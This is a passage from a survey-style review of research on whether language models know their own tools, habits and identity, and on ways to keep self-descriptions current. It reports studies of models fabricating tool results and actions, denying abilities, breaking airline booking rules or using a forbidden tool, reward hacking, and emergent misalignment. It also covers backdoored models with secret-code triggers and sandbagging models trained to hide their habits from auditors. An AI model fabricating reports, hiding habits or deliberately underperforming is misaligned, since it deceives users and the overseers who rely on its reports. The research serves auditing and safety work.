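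Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for made-up answers, but here it increased them. This was probably because the training rewarded success on tasks that tools could solve, so the model gained little reward by reporting that a tool was missing. The later preference training rewarded such reports, as well as correct calls when the right tool was available. It reduced the errors substantially, but they stayed above their original level, and the score on tool tasks fell by about a quarter.

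*ToolRLA* (2026) reports a change in the other direction. Its model's calls to non-existent tools fell from about 8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to less than 1 per cent after reinforcement learning. The prompt listed every valid tool, and a program rejected unknown names and returned an error message to the model. About 5 per cent of the supervised examples showed a model recovering from such an error. The paper gives one combined figure for all these measures, so the drop doesn't show how much the training improved the model's own account of its tools.

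### Actions that never happened

False reports of actions can depend on the harness, the program that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looked for fabricated tool use by 13 models in runs whose answers had the wrong content. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 per cent for Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 38.5 per cent.

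Among the proprietary models, 469 of these runs contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the request, so the tool result given in the answer was a guess.

A harness that stopped the model after each tool request would have prevented many of these reports. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs with the harness actually used and in 93.5 per cent with the standard tool-call interface. The fabrication rates therefore describe each model in one set-up and can't show whether fine-tuning caused the errors.

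A model can successfully call a tool and still give a false report if the tool returns nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests this by asking for an exact value that only a tool can supply, requiring the model to call the tool, and then returning an unusable result. The model can report the failure or make up a value. Earlier evaluations of tool use scored both responses the same because neither contained the requested value, so training on those scores would not favor the honest response.

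### How an unnecessary tool affects answers

Paturi and colleagues studied false denials by adding a tool that the model didn't need. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects. One question in each pair, such as a request for the current weather in Paris, called for a tool. The other, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, needed only general knowledge of the same subject.

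Six models answered the general-knowledge questions with and without the tool. Without it, they got 98.2 per cent right, so they knew the answers. With it, they got 63.5 per cent right, though scores varied greatly between models.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
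| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, so unnecessary calls can't explain most of its lost answers. Llama called it in about three-quarters of trials, and those calls probably caused many of its failures. The overall drop of about 35 percentage points therefore includes failures other than false denials.

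The losses were greatest where the tool's function closely resembled the question. For example, models given a tool for definite integrals often failed on indefinite ones. The researchers suggest that models mistake the tool's purpose for a limit on what they may answer, which would explain replies such as "I can only provide weather information."

These denials aren't stale, because the weights stayed the same throughout and no earlier set-up had limited Flash-Lite to the weather. The false claim appeared when the researchers connected the tool.

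Using the tool earlier in the same conversation had mixed effects. When the tool became available, models no longer correctly answered 1,056 questions that they had answered correctly without it. After they had used the tool for a suitable question, they answered 410 of these correctly again, but they stopped correctly answering 232 others. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope worked better and raised Flash-Lite's rate from 23.4 to 64.4 per cent, although such instructions also made models use the tool somewhat less when they needed it.

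The researchers asked each question only once per condition, so some individual changes could be due to chance. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as three of the models. Neither problem could plausibly explain a 76-point drop.

### Predicting refusals

A model's claims about what it may discuss can also be wrong. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested models on about 1,000 questions, some of them about crime or other dangerous topics. Each model predicted whether it would answer a question, then received the question in a separate session. In a third session, it judged whether its response had answered the question. The prediction counted as correct if it matched this judgement.

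OpenAI's o4-mini did best on this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Gemini's score may partly reflect formatting, because any reply in the wrong format counted as an error. The model's judgement of its own response could also have been wrong.

The 50 per cent baseline is too easy to beat. A model that answers 80 per cent of the questions can score 80 per cent by always predicting that it will answer, which requires no information about which topics it refuses.

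For nearly all the models, most errors were cases where the model predicted it would refuse a question and then answered it. We would expect this if developers had relaxed a model's refusals without updating its description of them, or if the models had learned from web text that chatbots refuse a lot. The study tested only one version of each model, so we can't tell from it whether the descriptions were stale or borrowed.

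### Predicting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. The models attempted the tasks separately from making the estimates, and every model solved fewer tasks than its estimates implied.

Most models could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher estimate of its chance of success to a randomly chosen task it solves than to one it fails, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly overconfident. If it solves half the tasks, and gives 95 per cent to each task it solves and 90 per cent to each one it fails, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its average estimate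 is 92.5 per cent, far above its 50 per cent success rate.

Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability increased, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. These findings compare different released models, not one network before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show that any estimate went stale. Staleness also wouldn't readily explain overconfidence, because new versions usually solve more programming tasks than old ones, and a model that repeated its predecessor's estimates would normally underestimate its own ability.

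The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A contract with success probability $p$ is worth $2p-1$ dollars on average, so a model that estimates its chances at 80 per cent would predict an average gain of 60 cents per contract. If it accepts every contract, it breaks even on average.

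The models' decisions were mostly sensible given their estimates, so their poor results came from overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet's estimates fell much less than the number of contracts it accepted, which suggests it became more cautious without learning much about which tasks it could do. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50 per cent, even though the results of the contracts it had accepted were still in the conversation.

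In the third experiment, ten models worked on 500 longer software problems and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the estimate after submitting an answer distinguished success from failure significantly better than the estimate after the first step. The other six did not improve significantly, even after seeing the code, using the tools and writing a solution.

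## Whether self-descriptions change when the weights do

The success estimates in those experiments came from finished models, so they can't show whether a model's self-description stays accurate after an update. To test this, researchers have to change a model's behaviour and then ask the model about it.

### Habits that nobody described

The best-known positive result comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without ever naming it. Lindsey describes one of these models, which had learned to make risky choices. When asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could write "The code I write is insecure". This ability to describe a trained habit without having learned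 the description is called behavioural self-awareness.

The models couldn't have copied these answers from identity data, because the training examples contained choices and code but no statements about the model. They might still have guessed "risk-seeking", since it is a common trait. Plunkett and colleagues ran a harder test, which Lindsey also describes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes, which general knowledge of AI systems wouldn't help a model guess. A model might learn, for example, to give three times as much weight to a flat's location as to its size. The models then reported these attribute weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

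This can happen with very little change to the network. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, is enough. A single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity, could reproduce the whole behavioural effect. These representations were specific to one domain, so the study found no universal signal that a model could use to detect a change in its habits.

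### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's self-description also changes back. They used emergent misalignment, in which narrow training can make a model broadly harmful; models trained on insecure code, for example, began to talk about harming people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then realigned each model by training it further on correct answers or secure code.

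To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, ten times each. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and only the worst of each ten counted. For the self-rating, each model had to say which of two traits, such as "harmless" and "harmful", applied to it. It did this by choosing a word, answering an unrelated question in a language that stood for one of the traits, using a rating scale and giving a number. These prompts contained no examples of the model's behaviour. The researchers also asked each model what it would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. The table below shows averages over the three model sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

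| | Measured harmfulness | Harmful preferences | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then realigned | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then realigned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, the self-ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness (rank correlation 0.79). But after realignment, the trivia models' self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour, which made the realignment look more effective than it was. Measured harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18 in the full-size GPT-4.1. The averages imply that it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56 in mini and nano together, yet their self-ratings dropped as well.

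The scoring may account for part of this gap. If a model gives a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time, the worst of ten answers will be harmful 89 per cent of the time. Halving the rate to 10 per cent lowers that figure only to 65 per cent. A self-rating that correctly described the typical answer would fall by half, so it would seem too optimistic next to the worst-of-ten score.

The trivia models may also have rated themselves as highly harmful simply because they had learned to answer questions wrongly, including questions about themselves. This would fit the finding that their ratings were high when they chose between two words and lowest when they gave a number. The insecure-code models are better evidence because their self-ratings also rose, even though their training contained no wrong answers to factual questions.

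Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned training may teach a model to describe itself as misaligned without any introspection. None of their four tests asked the models to rate another AI, so the models might have rated any assistant as harmful, not just themselves.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI assistants?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares how models behaved in nine evaluations with the models' own predictions of the results. The evaluations included tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking rules. The study tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the last three each tested with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

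Their test of sycophancy, the habit of giving in to users, shows how the scoring works. A model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in a subject such as law, and whenever it is right, the user insists that a different answer is correct. The model's rate for that subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. The researchers then describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. They correlate the predicted and measured rates across 23 subjects. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they don't help rank the subjects. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject also scores 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did by predicting that it would never give in.

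| What the predictor receives | Whose behaviour it describes | Correlation for sycophancy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Its own | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | Its own | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| The same rates, given to Claude Sonnet 4 | The tested model's | +0.37 | +0.28 |
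| The exact test items | Its own | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, given to the other models | Each model's own, then averaged | +0.43 | +0.35 |
| Nothing; the other models' measured rates are averaged | – | +0.67 | +0.53 |

The rise from +0.04 to +0.24 with more detailed questions may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model could predict its own rates fairly well from how assistants generally behave. For example, most assistants may give in more often about virology than about American history because they are less sure of the answers. The question about AI agents in general tests for this using the same items. Predictions for AI agents in general scored +0.28, and the difference from +0.24 could easily be chance.

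A model might answer the general question by imagining what it would do itself, so Blandfort and Pawar also used other models' answers about themselves. If the average of GPT-5.5's and Claude's predictions of their own sycophancy fits Llama better than Llama's own prediction does, Llama has shown no special knowledge of itself. Across the evaluations, other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour better than its own answers did. When Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

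Claude Sonnet 4, which was never one of the tested models, made better predictions from those models' measured histories than the models themselves did. A model with private knowledge of itself should make better use of its own record than an outsider would.

The original question about AI agents differed from the question about the model in more than its subject, so Blandfort and Pawar also controlled for wording. They described each situation in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question, from "you" to a typical capable AI assistant. The average correlations for the two versions differed by about 0.01.

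These comparisons would mean little if there were nothing specific to each model to predict. With 20 questions, a true rate of 30 per cent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even perfect predictions wouldn't correlate perfectly with the measurements. The researchers estimated the highest correlation $c$ that this noise allows and discarded cases where it was too low. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, then

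$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

estimates the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model. With $r_{\text{pool}}=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, it would be 56 per cent. For accuracy on exam questions it was only about 4 per cent, since models find the same subjects hard. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 97 per cent. Self-reports failed there too, with a correlation of +0.01. However, that test had only seven conditions, and even the models that received exact items saw only the start of a long interaction.

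In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They often answered the question about themselves with a policy, such as "I would not", and the general question with an estimate.

But asking about AI agents in general didn't always produce the more accurate prediction. One evaluation tested reward hacking by offering more exam credit for an answer the model believed was wrong. Models' predictions about themselves were on average 2 points too low, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

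The results don't rule out a small amount of self-specific knowledge. Models' predictions from the exact items were still weakly correlated with their own behaviour after the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour (partial correlation 0.12), mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy. This could reflect self-knowledge or a way of reading the items that the other models didn't share. In two other evaluations, an apparent advantage for models' own answers disappeared in the final test. This was one of three preregistered findings, out of 13, that failed to replicate. The frontier models' self-reports were not clearly better than the smaller models', but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

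### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for knowing its own habits, so its poor predictions about itself might be easy to fix. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, using yes-or-no questions from Anthropic's model-written evaluations, which cover 151 categories. "Yes" indicates a particular behaviour in some questions and "no" does in others, so a model that tends to agree will seem to show the behaviour more often when "yes" indicates it. This difference is the model's acquiescence gap, which varies much more between models than their overall rate of agreement does.

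Each training example listed several questions of one kind, and the model had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes". The target was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. The researchers then tested the models on 40 categories they had left out of training. They also remeasured each model's behaviour, because fine-tuning could have changed it.

| Model | Average change in the gap | Untuned predictions and behaviour | Tuned predictions and old behaviour | Tuned predictions and new behaviour |
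|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | +0.46 | +0.74 | +0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | +0.76 | +0.94 | +0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | +0.71 | +0.72 |

All four models became better at predicting their own gap, but the training also changed how often they said "yes". Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new, so it was partly describing the model it used to be. Blandfort and Pawar give Llama as their main example of this, because its behaviour changed most. But by the labels on their results, Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than its old. Gemma and DeepSeek changed so little that a description of the old model fitted the new one about equally well.

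A small example shows how the target moves. Suppose a model says "yes" to 80 per cent of a certain kind of question. Its developer trains it to report 80 per cent, but the training also makes it less agreeable, and its actual rate falls to 60. The report is now stale, and the training that was supposed to give the model self-knowledge made it so. The developer can measure the new rate and train the original model again, this time to report 60. Suppose that training it to report a rate $b$ always produces a model with an actual rate of

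$$f(b)=40+\frac{b}{4}.$$

| Round | Rate the model learns to report | Actual rate after training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 3 | 55% | 53.75% | 1.25 points |

The report becomes exact when $b=f(b)$, at about 53.3 per cent. The error shrinks to a quarter of its size in each round because changing the reported rate by one point changes the behaviour by only a quarter of a point. If the behaviour changed by more than one point, the errors would grow. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so it isn't known whether real models would converge in this way.

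A high correlation can also hide a stale description. Suppose a model reports rates of 80, 50 and 20 per cent for three kinds of question, but its actual rates have moved to 60, 55 and 40. The reports are wrong by 15 points on average, yet they correlate with the new rates at 0.96 because the order is the same. Llama's score of +0.93 therefore doesn't rule out large errors in its reported rates.

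Fine-tuning can also make self-reports look better by making a model more typical, and so easier for anyone to predict. For demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. A prediction based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, which leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The same calculation gives gains of 0.07 to 0.14 for the other three models. The improvement didn't carry over reliably to other subjects. Gemma's self-reports about sycophancy got worse, with the correlation falling from −0.11 to −0.34.

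The researchers also tried Binder and colleagues' training method, in which a model sees a single prompt and predicts a property of its own next answer, such as the second word. After 30,000 examples, Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but its average correlation for direct self-reports barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. A model can apparently learn to predict properties of its next answer without learning how it tends to behave.

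Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because the network already computes much of its next answer while processing the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to a report. No single run of the network contains a rate across many situations, so training can only teach the rate as a fact to memorize. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't examine the models' internal activity.

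### Broad changes and fine differences

The positive and negative results may be compatible, because the researchers asked different questions. Betley and Vaugrante asked about an overall trait in models that had changed in one large way. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a model shows a behaviour more often. Someone can know that they are impatient without knowing whether they are worse in queues or in traffic. Similarly, a model could correctly report that it had become more sycophantic but score zero on Blandfort and Pawar's test because it gave the same rate for every subject.

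This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *Strangers to Themselves* were also wrong about their overall levels. In an evaluation that pressed them to use a forbidden tool, every model said it would never use it. On average, the self-reports were 42 percentage points too low. But a model that misjudges its level can still correctly report the direction of a change. Blandfort and Pawar didn't train a harmful habit into models and then ask about it, so their results don't contradict Vaugrante's on this point.

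A self-rating could also change with the weights even if the model knew only what AI characters are generally like. According to the persona selection model, training on insecure code makes a malicious character more likely, and a malicious AI in a story would probably call itself harmful. The rating and the behaviour would then change together because both depend on the character. But the rating would be wrong wherever the behaviour didn't fit the stereotype. This could explain why the realigned mini and nano models went back to describing themselves much as a normal assistant would, although many of their answers were still harmful.

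The random decision weights in Plunkett's experiment are harder to explain this way, since no familiar character has them. They are the best evidence here that an update can also produce a specific self-description. The weights form a single decision rule that a model can apply to every choice, which may be easier to report than behaviour that varies with the situation.

A better test would combine the two designs. Researchers could train a model to take risks, then ask it about itself, about AI assistants in general and about the model it was trained from. If it called all of them risk-seeking, rather than only itself, training would have changed its idea of AI assistants and not just its description of itself. They could then train a second model to take risks only with money and see whether it reported that limit.

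### Access to internal states

A model might describe itself better if it could use its own internal activity as well as what it has learned about assistants. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes named a concept that had been injected into their internal activity, which suggests that they have some access to that activity. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

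In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the network's activity before that word, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason for saying it. Claude's reply therefore depended partly on an internal trace of what it had been about to say.

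This access was fragile. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Base models showed no net ability to detect injections, and versions of Claude with different post-training performed differently. An update could therefore change both a model's habits and its ability to report them.

Wang and colleagues gave a model a risk-seeking habit by training only a steering vector, and the model could still describe the habit. Lindsey thinks this ability may partly share a mechanism with noticing injected concepts, because an injected concept is also a vector added to the network's activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* makes a similar suggestion but notes that models can still describe a habit learned through a steering vector only some of the time.

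Unlike an injected concept, many habits may not be active when someone asks about them. A model asked how often it gives in to insistent users about law isn't facing such a user or answering a legal question, so it may have no current state of giving in to report. Lindsey injected mostly single-word concepts and left behavioural propensities to future work. He also compared different Claude models, rather than one model before and after a known change to its habits.

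## Keeping self-descriptions in step with the system

Models know so little about their own updates that developers have to supply most of the facts, which they can do through the prompt, the training data or a look-up tool. Each method keeps only some facts current, needs some work at every update, and fails in a different way.

### Facts in the system prompt

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) reproduces the model's July 2024 system prompt, which contains the assistant's name, its maker, the current date and a knowledge cutoff of August 2023. The date is a placeholder that software fills in for each conversation, so an answer that copies it gives the right date. The cutoff is fixed text and stays correct only if someone edits it when a newer model takes over.

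Prompts can also describe events that happened after the cutoff. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the cutoff of Claude Opus 5 as May 2026. In June, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and Willison (2026) quotes a notice about the suspension from Opus 5's prompt. According to the notice, Claude knows about the suspension "only from this notice" and should look for newer information when it can search.

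Such notices eventually become unnecessary. daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* reports that Anthropic dropped a clarification about Donald Trump's presidency from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026 and already covered it. Developers therefore have to delete old facts from the prompt at each release as well as add new ones.

In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic also warns the model that the user may have selected one of three Fable models and that a safeguard may have redirected the request to Opus 5. This helps the model explain why it isn't giving the name the user expects. But the model can't tell from the warning whether a particular request was redirected. If the routing software added a line only to redirected requests, the model could tell the user whether theirs was one of them.

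A prompt can also fail to match the product. One passage in Anthropic's prompt says that Claude can search a documentation page about Claude Tag, its version for Slack, but the next paragraph says that Claude "has no documentation access". According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The sentence about searching may have come from a version for other chats.

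Anthropic's system prompt updates don't apply to the API, so a programmer who writes no system prompt gets whatever self-description the weights produce. Even a correct prompt may not affect everything a model writes. One OLMo 2 model repeated the year given in its prompt but kept using verb tenses that fit a different year.

An operator can avoid many mistakes by generating the prompt automatically. The model's name can come from the running model's identifier, the tools from the list of working connections, and the date from the clock. A developer can store the maker and the training cutoff in a file with the weights, so that replacing the weights also replaces those facts.

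### Identity data for each release

Training on identity data can teach a model its correct name, even when no prompt states it. Early sets were tiny, including Tülu 3's 220 prompts and the similar hard-coded sets in the training data for Ai2's OLMo models. Models trained on them could still give the wrong name or maker.

The Marin Community, whose model has maintainers at Stanford, Open Athena and other institutions, has built a much larger set, which it finished generating in July 2026. The set contains 896,422 English conversations and about 100 million tokens, or roughly 4,000 conversations for each of Tülu 3's prompts. Marin intends them as a small part of a pretraining mixture, so the model would start learning its name long before post-training. The set is still small compared with the text it competes with. Olmo 3's pretraining data contain about 70 mentions of ChatGPT for every conversation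 in Marin's set.

Each conversation has eight fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| seed_id | An identifier for the seed that produced the conversation |
| content | The whole conversation as plain text, with a label for each speaker |
| messages | The same conversation as a list of separate messages |
| facet | One of ten aspects of identity, such as the name, the developer or a false premise |
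| topic | The particular fact in question, such as the release date |
| truth_status | "Known" if Marin's profile of the model supplies the fact, otherwise "unknown" |
| profile_id | The profile that the answer comes from |
| accepted_tokens | The number of tokens the generator counted |

A program combined these facets with different registers, social settings, attitudes and ways of asking, and GLM-5.2 wrote the users' messages. Some users are journalists checking facts or students comparing assistants. Some write in slang, and others make small talk before asking anything. Many start with a false belief, such as that NVIDIA built the model. The generator restricted the assistant's answers to approved wording, so the training set pairs the same few answers with many different questions.

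In the false-premise conversations, users suggest that the model is ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen or another well-known assistant. The model rejects the name, gives its own and denies that the other company trained it. This guards against borrowed names more directly than repeating "I am M2", because it covers the leading questions that surveys use.

Marin also teaches the model to disclose whose output it learned from. When a user asks whether it is a relabelled DeepSeek or a fine-tuned Kimi, the model answers that it was trained partly on data derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models, but that "those sources do not determine my identity". Other answers acknowledge contributions from NVIDIA and Ai2. The disclosure distinguishes the model's maker from the source of its training data, which people often confuse when a model gives the wrong name. It may not cover every source. Kimi K2.5 often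 calls itself Claude, so data from Kimi models could pass on Claude's name.

Marin acknowledges that some of the users' messages are awkward or fit the answer loosely. In one conversation, a user asks whether the organization running the model also built it, and the assistant lists the models behind its training data. In another, a user asks how the model should introduce itself and gets the maintainers' names but not the model's. Training on many such examples could make a model answer the wrong question. The set also covers only one language, although Tencent's Hy3 preview shows that a model can give its name in one language and almost never in another.

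The profile calls the model "Marin's Latest MoE" (mixture of experts, a type of network that uses only some of its parts for each token). When Marin releases a newer MoE, that name will be out of date in every copy of the old one, though the new model could reuse the same data accurately. A version number would stay true of the old weights, but the developer would have to write new data for each release.

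### Cleaning a teacher's answers

A developer who distils from another model can delete the teacher's name from the answers or replace it with the student's. The developer must repeat this for every new batch and add more names to the list with each new teacher. Automatic replacement can also damage ordinary text, such as by changing "Claude Monet" to "M2 Monet".

Replacing words in the teacher's answers mainly corrects the name and maker. If a teacher wrote "I'm Claude, my knowledge ends in January and I can't open links", replacing the name leaves the teacher's cutoff and its claim about tools. It is safer to remove the whole answer and write a new one from the student's own facts. Even then, learning the teacher's style can lead the student to use the teacher's name, as it did in the models trained on answers that didn't contain the name. Cleaning therefore works best together with identity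 data.

### Looking facts up

A model can look up facts about itself instead of remembering them. According to daily.dev, Anthropic added a tool search with Opus 4.7, and the model should use it before claiming that a capability is unavailable. The search covers deferred tools, whose descriptions stay out of the model's context until it needs them. If an operator adds a calendar tool to the searchable list, the model can find it without new training or a longer prompt.

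The same approach would work for prices, usage limits and the identifier of the model that is answering. When the system is updated, the developer only has to keep the configuration and documentation current, which it needs to do for its customers anyway. A look-up is probably the best source for facts that differ between customers or change during the day.

Looking up documentation only helps if the model does it, and a model that has learned to reply "I don't have access" may do so before it searches. A model that does search may find the wrong page, such as documentation for a newer version than the one the customer is using. A model with no tools can't look anything up, so its name and maker still need to be in the weights or the prompt.

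### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

If a fact changes often and the model can't look it up, admitting ignorance is better than guessing. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* instructs Claude to say it doesn't know when asked about message limits or prices, and to give the address of the support site. Anthropic can then change its prices without editing the prompt.

Marin trains this habit into the weights. When asked about facts missing from its profile, including the release date, the host and most of the architecture, the assistant answers, "That information is not known, so I should not guess." For many of these facts, "I don't know" would be more accurate, because the developers do know the answer. One example is a student's question about whether the model is a transformer (the standard design for language models).

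An admission of ignorance can also go stale. If a model has learned from thousands of conversations that nobody knows who is hosting it, it might repeat this even when the system prompt contains the operator's company name. The published examples of Marin's data contain only user and assistant messages, so a model can't learn from them to check the system prompt first.

Paired training examples could teach a model to rely on the system prompt for the name of its host. In one example, the system prompt names the host, and the assistant repeats the name when asked. In the other, the user asks the same question but the prompt doesn't include the name, so the assistant says it doesn't know. If the developer uses many different hosts across the examples, the model can't succeed by memorizing one and has to learn to use the prompt.

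### Adapters that report changes in the weights

The methods so far work only for facts that someone already knows. They can't reveal that fine-tuning has made a model more willing to help with fraud if nobody has checked. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get this information from the model by training a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed.

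They start with a model $M$ and fine-tune it in many different ways to produce $M_1,\dots,M_n$, each with a known change that has a description $y_i$. They then train a single adapter $A$ to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q),$$

where $q$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and $M_i\oplus A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter attached. The question and the adapter are the same for every model, so only the differences between the models can tell the adapter which description to produce. After training, the researchers attach it to a fine-tuned model it has never seen.

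In the first experiment, each of 4,760 models had learned to work one topic, such as basketball, into its answers when a message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the rest. Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the answer matched the topic. A second adapter, which summarized news stories that a model had learned, scored 4.22.

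Each adapter was nearly useless on the other's task, scoring about 1.2. An adapter trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of 100 right in any of the five models tested. The researchers suggest that a model can reveal a habit by producing a version of it, but to find the code it would have to work backwards through whatever circuit detects it.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got much broader results with larger models and more varied habits, such as adding spelling mistakes or playing down fire risks. They also added preference training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified 59 per cent of the habits, compared with 53 per cent using the next-best tool. The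 investigator had ten guesses for each model, so a developer would still have to pick out the right one.

The adapter's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues found that it often reports habits from its own training set when a model has none of them. They also tested it on two models that sandbagged, or deliberately performed badly. The adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers from these models and in 15.8 per cent from AuditBench models that didn't sandbag. A single report of sandbagging therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is doing it.

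The adapter also works better for new habits than for old ones. It reported two hidden habits in 22 and 26 per cent of answers when fine-tuning had added them to the base model, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when the base model already had them. This suits updates, where a developer mainly wants to know how M2 differs from M1. But an adapter for one base model doesn't fit a new one with a different architecture, and training another takes hundreds of example models.

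Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied a more realistic case, in which the changes could be side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They gave each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and compared its answers with those of the original model. The adapter had to report whether the fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

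They also changed the adapter's design. Let $x$ be the input to one layer of the network, $W_0$ the layer's original weights and $\Delta h$ what the fine-tuning adds to its output. The usual adapter has matrices $A$ and $B$ and produces

$$h=W_0x+\Delta h+BAx.$$

Within that layer, it computes its contribution from $x$ alone. The new version receives the original output and the fine-tuning's addition separately:

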